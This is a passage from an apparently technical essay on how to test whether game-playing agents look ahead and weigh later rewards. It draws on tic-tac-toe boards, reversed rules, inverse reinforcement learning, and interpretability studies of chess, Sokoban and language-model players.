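A single discount factor is a simplification. Some people also discount everything in the future by one extra factor, whether it comes tomorrow or next year, which economists call present bias. Abbring and colleagues found that choices determine the product of the two factors fairly precisely, but that the two are hard to separate. The present value of a win on the next turn depends only on the product, so the fork board can't separate them at all.

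### What a pass supports

A pass on a forced-win board is evidence that γ is above 0 if three conditions hold:

1. The player acts on a reward that is the same for every move on that board, as it is when only the end of the game pays.
2. The player chooses moves by their return, as it estimates it, against the kind of opponent that it expects.
3. Luck, a fixed way of breaking ties and similar habits don't explain the pass.

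Without the first condition, a pass is evidence only against γ = 0 combined with a reward for the final result, not against γ = 0 with some other reward.

The first condition can fail in ordinary ways. Suppose that, to speed up learning, a designer gives a reward of 1 for each threat a move creates. This reward can be computed without solving the game. On the fork board, cell 4 creates two threats, cells 5 and 7 create one each, and cells 3 and 8 create none. A player with γ = 0 and this reward always picks cell 4, in all eight orientations.

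A tester can detect the threat counter with the forced-draw board where O has the centre and X has to block at cell 8. The block creates no threat and each of the other four moves creates one, so the threat counter never blocks. But each such board rules out only one or a few alternative rewards, and none rules out the reward that consists of F's values. Abbring and Daljord found the same limit in their models. Choices can sometimes contradict an exclusion restriction, but a false restriction can also fit the data perfectly, and a researcher then has to argue for it "on other grounds".

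### When a tester knows the reward

The tester of a game program has a great advantage over an economist because somebody wrote the reward down. For a small table trained on final results, like the tic-tac-toe players of Marivate and Marwala, the code gives the reward and the discount factor. The first condition is then about as secure as it can be, but the test is least useful because the code already gives the answer. Its main use in this case is to check whether the training worked.

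Reports of larger programs often describe the reward as well. AlphaZero's only reward was the result of the game, which meets the first condition. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from Stockfish's estimates, much as M learns from F's values, so its high score on chess puzzles is good evidence of skill but no evidence that it gives weight to later rewards. The language models that took TTT-Bench were trained on enormous amounts of text and many kinds of task, so nobody can say what reward, if any, applies to a move in tic-tac-toe. Finding a fork shows that such a model can find forks, but the model may not have a well-defined γ.

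With a neural network, the reward used in training may also differ from the reward the player acts on. Rewards determine how training adjusts the network, but after training it produces moves without receiving any rewards. Saying that it acts on a reward means that its moves are the ones that would maximise that reward. If training went well, it is reasonable to assume that the network's moves maximise the training reward on positions like those in training. The assumption is less secure on test boards, which are often positions that good play avoids. For example, a network trained on final results may have learned to make threats because threats usually led to wins. This habit is enough to pass the fork board, so a pass fits both a far-sighted objective pursued with imperfect skill and a myopic objective that values threats.

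A tester could look for such a habit by comparing moves that lead to the same result against perfect play. On the fork board, cells 5 and 8 both lead to a draw, but only cell 5 makes a threat. But a far-sighted player that learned from weak opponents would also prefer cell 5, because X wins more often after cell 5 than after cell 8 against an opponent who moves at random. To interpret a preference for cell 5, the tester therefore needs to know which opponents the player learned from.

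Looking inside the program can fail to distinguish F from M. If both are tables, F's table stores its values. M has γ = 0, so its table stores the average reward for each move, and those rewards are F's values. The two tables are therefore identical. F and M differ in how they got these numbers, and in how the numbers would change if training continued after a change to the rules or the rewards.

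## Tests that change the payoffs, the rules or the goal

More boards of the same kind can't distinguish the far-sighted player F from M, its γ = 0 copy, or show how large F's γ is. A tester can learn more by changing what a result is worth, how the game works or what the player has to achieve, and then checking whether the player's moves change to match. This only works if the player can find out about the change.

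### A draw worth half a win

This test uses the match game again, with a win worth 1, a loss worth 0, and one step between the player's successive turns. With 11 matches in the pile, the player can force a win by taking two, and makes the winning move three of its own turns later. The tester offers the player one chance to end the game immediately as a draw worth 0.5 instead of moving. The win is worth γ³, so the player should play on only if γ³ is greater than 0.5, or γ is above about 0.79. With γ = 0.7, the win is worth 0.34 and the player takes the draw. With γ = 0.9, it is worth 0.73 and the player plays on. A player with γ = 0 always takes the draw, so it can't pass the test through luck or a tie-breaking habit.

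If the draw pays d and the win comes k turns later, the player should play on when γ is above the k-th root of d:

| Draw pays | Win 1 turn later | Win 3 turns later | Win 10 turns later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Several offers together narrow γ to a range. A player that refuses 0.5 but accepts 0.75 when the win is three turns away has a γ between 0.79 and 0.91.

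Changing the payoff for a draw helps to measure γ only if the draw is available immediately. On the fork board, the drawing moves are rewarded only when the board is full, two of X's turns later. If a draw is worth 0.5, those moves have a return of 0.5γ² and the fork has a return of γ, which is larger for every γ above 0. Changing the payoff on that board therefore adds no information about γ.

The payoff for a loss matters too. Chess tournaments score a win, draw and loss as 1, ½ and 0, while AlphaZero's training used 1, 0 and −1. Both scales lead to the same choices without discounting, but not with it. On AlphaZero's scale, a draw now is worth 0 and any later win is worth more, so even a player with γ = 0.1 plays on for the win. A tester who assumed the tournament scale would wrongly conclude that this player's γ was above 0.79.

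A player that makes mistakes can look impatient. Suppose a player has γ = 1 but has a 10 per cent chance of making a losing mistake at each of its three later turns. If its estimates reflect these mistakes, it values the win at 0.9³ = 0.73. A perfect player with γ = 0.9 gives the win the same value, so the two accept and refuse the same offers. The tester can tell them apart by removing the offer and having each player finish the game many times. The perfect player will win every game, while the other will win about 73 per cent.

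### Reversed rules

The draw offer assumes that the player has learned what a draw now pays. Many game programs are frozen, meaning that their numbers no longer change after training, and a frozen program has no way of learning this. Reversing the rules of tic-tac-toe, so that whoever completes three in a row loses, makes the problem easy to see. These are the results on the fork board if both sides play as well as possible:

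```
X  O  3
4  5  X
7  8  O
```

| X's move | Ordinary rules | Reversed rules |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | win | loss |
| 5, 7 or 8 | draw | loss |
| 3 | loss | draw |

Under the reversed rules, X loses by taking cell 4, because X then can't take 5 or 7 without completing a line. O takes 3, X takes 8, O takes 5 or 7, and X has to take the other. Cell 3, the only losing move in the ordinary game, is now the only move that avoids a loss. If O replies at 8, X takes 4 and O has to complete a line at 5 or 7. After any other reply, X takes 8 and the game is a draw.

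A frozen network that learned the ordinary game still plays cell 4, because its input is the position, which is the same under both sets of rules. A random player does better, since it picks cell 3 one time in five.

In every training game, aiming to win and aiming to make three in a row had the same result, so training could not have favoured one aim over the other. The network would also repeat its old move whatever its reward had been, because its input includes neither the rules nor the reward. The repeated move is therefore not evidence that the network aimed only to make three in a row. For a player like this, the objective describes the training better than it describes the policy. The same applies to γ. Training with γ = 0.95 affects the moves, but the finished network contains no setting for γ that a tester could change or that could respond to a new payoff.

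Larger games give the same result. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) trained networks on Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and another network on a reversed version in which the player who makes the connection loses. All the networks played with a search of 800 simulations per move. In 300 games of reversed Hex on an 11-by-11 board, the network trained on ordinary Hex won none against the network trained on the reversed game. The reversed-Hex network likewise won no games of ordinary Hex against the network trained on it. Unfamiliar boards alone don't explain this, because the 11-by-11 network from ordinary Hex won all its games on 13-by-13 and 19-by-19 boards against networks trained on those sizes, though for fewer rounds.

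The search followed the reversed rules in those games, but it probably rarely reached the end of a game on such a large board and so relied on the network's outdated estimates. In tic-tac-toe, a search can reach every ending, so a program would play correctly once its search used the new rule. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (2024) reports a similar problem in a task where an agent crosses a slippery grid. The more conditions differed from those in training, the further AlphaZero fell behind a method that also uses fresh simulations. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (Tamassia and Böhmer, 2025) reports that simple changes to standard AlphaZero can considerably improve its play when the environment changes, even with little search.

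A player that continues to train can adapt to reversed rules, but not always fully. Soemers and colleagues trained each network for another 20 hours on its new game. Some networks that had moved to a game with a different win condition still lost most of their games to networks trained only on that game.

### Two versions of the same game

Reversing the rules changes the reward. A tester can instead keep the reward fixed, change something else and let the player learn again. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this can reveal the reward. Their players sometimes err, and their choice probabilities follow the same exponential formula as the previous section's odds for the fork board.

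As before, a tester can't recover the reward from one such player, even if they know γ. All three rewards in the table lead a player with γ = 0.9 to prefer the fork to cell 5 by 37 to 1. The table shows what each player would do after training again with γ = 0.3, or with γ = 0.9 against an opponent that moves at random. (It ignores the player's own later mistakes.)

| Reward | Odds of the fork over cell 5 at γ = 0.3 | Odds against a random opponent |
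|---|---|---|
| 1 for winning | 3.3 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.45 for this fork and 0.5 for winning | 11 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 0.9 for this fork | 37 to 1 | 37 to 1 |

A smaller γ reduces the value of a later win but not of an immediate reward. A random opponent usually fails to block, so cell 5 becomes almost as good as the fork for a player that wants to win. A random opponent makes no difference to a player that only wants the fork. Either change is therefore enough to identify the reward.

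In a longer game, the values of later positions also change with γ, so Cao and colleagues solve equations for all positions at once. Their theorem covers two players with the same reward but different discount factors, or in environments where the same moves have different consequences. If the moves' consequences vary enough, only one reward function fits both players, apart from a constant added to every reward. If every move led to the same next position, the future would add the same amount to each move's value, so changing γ would not affect the choices.

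Another test used a small artificial problem with 10 situations and 5 actions. The program first used only the choices of a player with γ = 0.95, and found rewards that reproduced those choices almost exactly but were wrong. With the choices of a player with γ = 0.25 as well, it recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

Cao and colleagues also point out that many methods for inferring rewards tacitly assume a myopic player, because they treat an action's probability as depending only on that action's reward. On the fork board, such a method would attribute the whole preference to an immediate reward for the fork, so it would always describe F as M.

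A single frozen game policy doesn't meet the theorem's conditions in three ways:

- It is only one policy, and the theorem needs two that share a reward.
- It usually makes its best move every time, so its choices show the order of the values but not the differences between them.
- The tester has to know both discount factors, but γ is what the test is supposed to measure.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, dropped the last of these requirements. They assume that several experts share a reward but have different discount factors, and they infer the reward and the discount factors together. One of their examples is doctors who take patients off ventilators at different speeds. Each extra expert adds more equations than unknowns, which makes the answer more precise.

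One of their three test problems resembles the draw offer, with a small reward nearby and a large one further away. Given the exact choices of three experts, they tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. In each problem, a reward function could fit the choices only when all three discount factors were correct. With two experts in the simplest problem, every pair of discount factors fitted, each with its own reward function, and about 40 per cent of these functions transferred poorly to new tasks. One of their practical algorithms estimated the three discount factors in that problem as roughly 0, 0.35 and 1. These estimates were inaccurate, but they ranked the experts correctly by patience.

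Testing a game program with these methods requires somebody to train several copies with the same reward, and that person usually knows γ already. The methods are more useful for studying people and learners whose settings are secret.

### Players that take the goal as an input

Some players take a goal as an input along with the position. A tic-tac-toe network, for example, could have an extra input that indicates whether the reversed rules apply. After training on both games, it should play 4 on the fork board under the ordinary rules and 3 under the reversed ones. A player that guesses would get both right only 4 per cent of the time. Getting both right shows that the player responds to the rules, but the player could still consist of two separate tables, with the extra input selecting one of them. To rule this out, a tester has to use goals that were not used in training.

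Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a tester can use the choices of a player that succeeds at many goals to work out how likely each move is to lead to each next position, without looking inside the player. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one position and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in it. The proof applies to a player whose chance of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the player's failure rate.

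The method offers the player a choice between two bets. Suppose an opponent replies in a corner 70 per cent of the time in a certain position, and the tester wants to estimate this rate. The player can open in the centre and try to get the corner reply at most k times in its next ten visits to that position, or open on an edge and try to get it more than k times. The opening move shows which bet the player chose. A perfect player chooses "more than k" when k is 6 or less, because the chance of seven or more corner replies is 65 per cent. It switches at k = 7, because the chance of seven or fewer is 62 per cent. The tester divides the switching point by the number of visits to get the estimate, 7/10 = 0.7.

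If P is the true probability, Richens and colleagues' first theorem guarantees an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten visits correspond to a depth of 21, so the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 0.14 here. With 100 visits and a depth of 201, the limit is about 0.05, or 0.06 if the player's failure rate is 0.5. A player that is good at long goals must therefore have learned a lot about how its environment behaves, even if it often fails. The theorem doesn't show that the player uses this knowledge to plan.

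Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in random environments with 20 situations and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for players trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for players trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every player failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow for. But these players had an explicit model of the environment and planned with it, so the experiment shows only that the method can recover a model known to exist.

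Their second theorem is about myopic players, whose goals all have to be achieved immediately after the next move. Even a perfect myopic player's choices place no limits on any of the probabilities. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then equally good, so a tester who sees only the choices can't rule this environment out, whether the chance of reaching a given position is 0.1 or 0.9.

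This result is limited, because a tester who already knows part of the environment can learn more from a myopic player. For example, if edge moves reach the target position 60 per cent of the time and the player prefers the centre, the centre must reach it at least 60 per cent of the time. A tester can also learn a great deal about tic-tac-toe from M's moves, although M has γ = 0, because whoever set M's rewards had already solved the game. In the theorem, the tester chooses the goals and the player gets no help from rewards set this way.

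Both theorems assume a finite, unchanging environment in which every situation can eventually be reached from every other. A single game of tic-tac-toe violates the last assumption because players can't remove marks, but a series of games satisfies it because each game starts with an empty board. An opponent that is still learning changes the environment, so the tester has to use a fixed one. A more basic problem is that a policy for a single game doesn't take a goal as an input, so the tester can't offer it the two bets and neither theorem applies.

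## Whether a player that passes is looking ahead

A player that finds the winning move on a test board may have worked out the opponent's replies, applied a rule about the current position or recalled a stored answer. The move alone doesn't show which, so researchers have looked inside networks for signs of look-ahead. With language models, they have also studied the reasoning a model writes before it moves. A network that certainly doesn't look ahead is a useful comparison.

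### A network that follows a list of rules

*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) describes a tic-tac-toe network whose 15,781 weights were written by a language model instead of learned through training. To choose a move, the network passes the position through its layers once and scores each cell, without generating any replies or later positions.

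The network checks conditions on the current position. One of its units takes k inputs that are each 0 or 1, adds them up and subtracts k − 1, and outputs 0 if the result is negative. The output is 1 only when all k inputs are 1, so a unit can check whether, say, X has cell 1 while cells 4 and 7 are free. Each condition that holds adds points to a cell, in this order of priority:

1. complete a line;
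2. block the opponent's line;
3. make a fork;
4. block the opponent's fork;
5. take the centre, then the opposite corner, then any corner, then a side.

The points at each level are at least 100 times those at the level below, so lower conditions can never outweigh a higher one. Another 80 units each detect one complete position where the list would be wrong, and override it.

On the fork board, X has cells 1 and 6, O has cells 2 and 9, and neither player can complete a line in one move. Cell 4 is on two lines that each contain one X and no O, so X makes a fork by playing there, and the network does. The same condition identifies the fork in the other seven orientations. The network also blocks at cell 8 on the forced-draw board. Garrido Merchán tested the network against every possible sequence of replies, and it never lost, whether it moved first or second.

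All the planning happened before play. Whoever put forks on the list of rules knew why they win, and the method allows its user to solve the game by exhaustive search first, as long as only the answers go into the weights. Eight kinds of rule and 80 exceptions cover all 4,520 unfinished positions of tic-tac-toe, so passing the tests on such a small game is very weak evidence of look-ahead.

In larger games, networks written in the same way did well on short tests and badly on long ones:

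| Game | Short test | Long test |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, standard board | won at least 99.5% of games against random moves | lost all 800 games against a program that searches four plies |
| King and rook against king | gave checkmate in 84.9% of positions where one move was enough | won 0.57% of 3,000 games against the most stubborn defence |
| King and queen against king | gave checkmate in all positions where one move was enough | won 9.13% of 3,000 games against the most stubborn defence |

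The stronger side can force checkmate within 16 moves in the rook endgame and within 10 in the queen endgame. A short list of rules evidently doesn't produce a plan that long, so playing out a long forced win by rules is much harder than finding the last move. But playing one out doesn't prove look-ahead either, since a network with one stored entry per position plays both endgames perfectly, and a trained network can hold far more rules than anyone would write down.

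### Future moves inside a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) published the first result of this kind for a strong game-playing network, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine similar to AlphaZero, without the engine's search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and each layer computes a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares.

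To find positions that simple rules wouldn't solve, Jenner and colleagues took 900,000 online puzzles and removed those that a smaller version of the network could solve and those that the full network got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White gives checkmate on the third ply by moving a rook to h4. If the network works out this line, information stored at h4 should influence its decision to play the knight to g6.

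They tested this with activation patching:

1. They changed one detail of the position, such as removing a piece, so that the network preferred a different move while the smaller network hardly reacted.
2. They ran the network on the original position, but at one layer they replaced the activations of one square with those from the changed position.
3. They measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move.

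Replacing the activations of the third ply's square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The same replacement on the most influential of 61 other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. Those 61 leave out the changed square and the one where the first ply lands.

In the early layers, the square that mattered most was the one where the two positions differed. In the middle layers it was the third ply's square, and in the late layers it was the first ply's square. Information about the later move therefore seems to reach the present move between the middle and late layers.

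Jenner and colleagues found one route by which information about the third ply reaches the first ply's square. It runs through an attention head, a part of the network that copies information between squares and has a weight for every pair of them. In one of the network's 360 heads, the weight from the third ply's square to the first ply's square was often the largest. Setting this one weight to 0, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to 0 together had a much smaller effect.

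Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. A "rook head", for example, connects squares that a rook could travel between. When the third ply moved a rook, Jenner and colleagues cut the rook heads' connections out of the square where it would land. This keeps the network from using information about what the rook would attack from there. The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles, while cutting the heads for other pieces made little difference.

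They also trained a probe, a simple program for reading a fact from the network's activations. It predicted with 92 per cent accuracy where the piece moved on the third ply would land. The same kind of probe was only 15 per cent accurate on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't computing the answer by itself.

Jenner and colleagues' evidence applies to the kind of puzzle they selected, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. In 83 per cent of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square where the player's first move landed, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. An ordinary fork may well need only a rule like the one in the hand-written network.

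*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer lines in the same network. Replacing the activations at the fifth ply's square also affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Replacing those at the seventh ply's square had a weak effect, and a probe predicted that square poorly, though better than on a random network. The head that carries information back from the third ply also carries it back from the fifth.

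Cruz also tested whether the network compares different lines, a question Jenner and colleagues had left open. In 609 puzzles, the network was almost equally likely to choose either of two good first moves. Disrupting the third ply's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move, as expected if later moves count in favour of each line.

Cruz couldn't determine whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The network may, for example, recognise a knight sacrifice and the rook's checkmate as one pattern and recall both moves together. The experiment with the piece heads counts against pure recall, because the network did worse when it lost information about what the piece would do from its future square. Either way, the network computes something about later plies while choosing the current one, and no part of the hand-written network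 does this.

### Plans in a box-pushing agent

The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. The agent can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible. Several groups have studied a network design for this game that runs its three layers three times before each action and carries its activations over to the next step. The network learned from rewards, without being given a search procedure or a model of the rules.

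Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide what it does. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. On the grid, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some levels the predicted path first followed a shorter route, then switched to a longer one when the shorter one turned out to be blocked.

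They then tried to change the agent's plan in levels with a short route, which it normally took, and a long one. They added the activation pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. With random patterns of the same size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

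The plan also improves with time, which a stored answer wouldn't do. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the probes' predictions of its later actions became steadily more accurate.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe on their own copy of the network could predict at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. Forcing the agent to idle for six steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. Without these idle steps, the agent often walked in a circle before touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points for every step. The idle steps removed about three quarters of these circles, so the agent had probably learned to walk in circles to gain computing time.

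In a later study of this network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the plan forms. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the grid. A high number in a "down" channel means that a box on that square will move down. The process works roughly like this:

1. The network marks the first squares of possible paths next to boxes and targets.
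2. Its connections extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase its last few squares, so that another path can take over.
4. Where two paths conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that clearing what 59 path-holding channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. When they multiplied the strength of the connections that extend paths by 1.4, the network solved a level on a 40-by-40 grid, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 grids. It can't have stored the solution to a level of that size, so it must have worked one out.

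Researchers disagree about whether this is search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used the word only for generating several plans, estimating how well each would turn out and choosing the best. They found a plan in their network but no sign of such estimates, though they had low confidence in that conclusion. Bush and colleagues say the same kind of network does something like a search from both ends at once. Either description counts as look-ahead for a test board.

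### A one-move reward that taught whole games

Nobody has found anything so clear in language models that play tic-tac-toe. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. In each exchange, the model saw a position, wrote some reasoning and gave one move. It earned rewards for giving a best move, for giving a legal move and for using the correct format. The exchange ended after that one move, so in terms of the game this was training with γ = 0.

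The models still learned to play whole games, because the labels came from a program that had solved tic-tac-toe. A move that kept a forced win earned its reward immediately, just as the myopic player M received the far-sighted player's values. A model that gets every label right therefore plays every game perfectly. The program scored a win as 10 minus the number of plies it takes, so the labels also favored quick wins over slow ones.

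Training raised the best model's share of correct moves from 8 to 76 per cent. In complete games, 77 per cent of its moves were optimal. It never made an illegal move, whereas the untrained model forfeited 121 of its 160 games. The trained model still lost 84 of its 154 games.

Several moves are often equally good in tic-tac-toe, so choosing legal moves at random works better than one might expect. In positions with five or more legal moves, the best model was right 63.6 per cent of the time, against 39.2 per cent for random choice. With one or two legal moves, it was right 83.1 per cent of the time, against 76.0 per cent for random choice. The model's lead over random choice was larger when it had more legal moves, so it had more skill in those positions than its raw scores suggest.

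Nagar and Tan also compared the model's answers on rotated and reflected versions of the same board. When each board in a pair had a single best move, the model chose equivalent moves in 60.0 per cent of pairs if the board had appeared in training in some orientation, and in 62.7 per cent if it hadn't. A player that understood the position would score 100 per cent. If a test required correct answers on all eight versions, this model could pass on at most about 60 per cent of such boards.

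Even before training, probes on the models' activations identified without error whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. They were much worse at identifying the strategic situation, such as "guaranteed win" or "must block". In the best model, the score for this was 0.686 before training and 0.684 after, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training made the model a much better player but did not make forced wins any easier to identify from its activations.

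This is weak evidence that the models don't look ahead. Nagar and Tan read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written any reasoning, so they would have missed any look-ahead that took place in the text. The reasoning does sometimes contain plans. Here O is to move:

```
O  O  X
X  X  6
7  O  X
```

The model wrote that O should take cell 6, after which X would have to block, and that this would "force a win". Nagar and Tan correctly count the move as optimal, but it is optimal only because O has already lost. X threatens to win at both 6 and 7, and O can block only one, so both legal moves lose and the solver accepts either. A tester who saw this plan followed by the optimal move might easily have mistaken it for successful look-ahead.

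### When written look-ahead doesn't decide the move

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, asked whether language models use the look-ahead that they write. The models played four-in-a-row on a grid of four rows and nine columns, where a player can take any free cell. The researchers held a tournament between 27 models and analysed 9,696 turns from the 14 whose full reasoning they could read. For each turn, another language model arranged the moves and replies that the player had mentioned into a tree.

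The average depth of these trees ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models. Chen and colleagues compare this with an estimate of 4 to 6 plies for people playing the same game, from a 2023 study by van Opheusden and colleagues, which also found that stronger players look further ahead. The comparison is rough because van Opheusden and colleagues inferred depth from people's moves by fitting a model of how they choose, whereas Chen and colleagues counted moves in a written text.

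They then tested which parts of the tree could predict the move that the model played. They scored positions with a formula that counts each player's unfinished lines and gives some weight to the centre. Four rules turned these scores into a prediction:

- The **full-tree** rule scores the positions at the ends of the written lines and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option.
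- The **myopic** rule scores only the position directly after each candidate move.
- The **discount** rule mixes the two. The value of a position is (1 − γ) times its own score plus γ times the value of the best continuation for whoever is to move.
- The **no-tree** rule ignores the text and scores every legal move.

Suppose a model writes about moves A and B. The position after A scores 3, but the opponent's best reply lowers it to −2. The position after B scores 1, and the best reply lowers it to 0. The full-tree rule predicts B and the myopic rule predicts A. Under the discount rule, A is worth 3 − 5γ and B is worth 1 − γ, so it predicts B if γ is above 0.5. Here γ is the weight given to the written analysis, not the discount factor on rewards. A model could have any objective and still ignore its own analysis.

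The myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule for every model. On turns where only one of the two was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. When Chen and colleagues fitted the discount rule, γ was close to 0 for every model. But for people, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that a rule that searches the tree predicted moves better than one that doesn't.

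A correlation of this sort could have other causes, so Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the reasoning from three models and let them choose again:

| What they removed | How often the move changed, for each model |
|---|---|
| the final statement of the decision | 0.0 to 2.1% |
| that statement and everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| that statement and everything about the most discussed rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
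| that statement and the deeper analysis of the chosen move, but not the paragraphs on its immediate effect | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |

The text therefore influences the move, and nearly all of that influence comes from the paragraphs on a move's immediate effect. Restoring the deeper analysis as well reduced the changes by at most 2.1 percentage points. The experiment doesn't rule out that the remaining paragraphs already contained a verdict based on the deeper analysis, such as a remark that the move wins. The deeper analysis could then have mattered when the model wrote it, even though removing it later had little effect.

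If a model does choose this way, it can still pass many forced-win boards. On the fork board, a formula that counts unfinished lines can favour cell 4 without considering the opponent's reply, much as the threat counter did. The fork scores in TTT-Bench could therefore come from a player that judges only the position after its own move. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats, which would help them block, also won more games in the tournament.

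Boards test look-ahead better when they require searching more plies and the best move looks unremarkable after one. Chen and colleagues' result also goes out of date quickly, because newer models have since overtaken GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which were in the tournament. Their analysis left out every model whose developer shows only summaries of its reasoning.

### Look-ahead and the objective

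Evidence from inside a network can show that it works out later moves without showing what objective those moves serve. Jenner and colleagues studied a version of Leela trained by supervised learning to match the searches of an earlier network, with no reward or discount factor in its own training. It still looks ahead, because knowing the third ply helps it predict what a search would choose.

The same reasoning applies to a player with γ = 0, such as M. If it has no table of the values it receives as rewards, it has to estimate them, and working out the opponent's replies is a good way to do that. Nagar and Tan's models were in this situation during training.

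Sokoban provides more evidence about the objective, because the rewards are known and sometimes conflict. The agent in the 2024 study earned 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for completing the level. In some levels, pushing the first box onto a target too early makes the level impossible to complete. If the full solution to such a level takes 30 steps and we count only these two rewards, the agent should avoid the early push when 10γ³⁰ is greater than 1, or γ is above about 0.93.

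In levels that the agent solved with six idle steps but not without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it had no idle steps. When it had them, it waited. Its weights were the same in both cases, so a difference in γ can't explain the change in behaviour. The agent took the early point because its plan wasn't ready, and gave up that point for a later reward once the plan was ready, which is evidence of a far-sighted objective.

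That conclusion depends on knowing the rewards and watching the agent choose between them, and the probes alone wouldn't support it. They show where the agent will push the boxes, but an agent with γ = 0 that received a reward for every step along the correct path could form the same plan. Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for a number inside the network that rates each plan, which might have shown how much a later reward counts, but they didn't find one.

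## What a failed board shows

Even with far-sighted training, the Sokoban agent pushed its first box too early, and Marivate and Marwala's tic-tac-toe players struggled with the hard boards. A tester therefore has to know how often far-sighted players fail a board before treating a failure on it as evidence of γ = 0. In some games, far-sighted players fail almost as often as a player that guesses.

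### A rule that networks struggle to learn

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Perfect play follows from a short calculation. Suppose the piles hold 3, 4 and 5 matches, and write each number as a sum of fours, twos and ones:

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
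| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A position is lost for the player to move exactly when every column has an even number of 1s. Here the twos column has a single 1, so the player to move can win, but must change that column and no other to do it. Taking two matches from the pile of 3 does this and leaves 1, 4 and 5. The same change to another pile would turn the 4 into a 6 or the 5 into a 7, and players can't add matches. Only one of the 12 legal moves wins, and none of the 12 ends the game, so a player with γ = 0 that guesses passes this board one time in 12.

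Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim against itself. As in AlphaZero's training, they labelled every position with the game's full, undiscounted result, so the labels did not favour quick rewards. The smallest game started with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the larger ones added a pile of 11 and then one of 13.

| Piles | Possible positions | How often the value network could tell won positions from lost ones |
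|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, the same as guessing |

With seven piles, the policy network's top move was correct hardly more often than a random legal move. These players trained for exactly the kind of objective that a forced-win test is meant to detect, yet they would have failed most forced-win boards. Their ratings against earlier versions of themselves still rose for most of the training.

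Search didn't always help. With piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the largest pile. The five-pile network put 97.4 per cent of its probability on taking eight. Its value network correctly rated taking eight as losing, but the search spends most of its simulations on moves that the policy network favours. In more than four million simulations, it tried the winning move about nine times.

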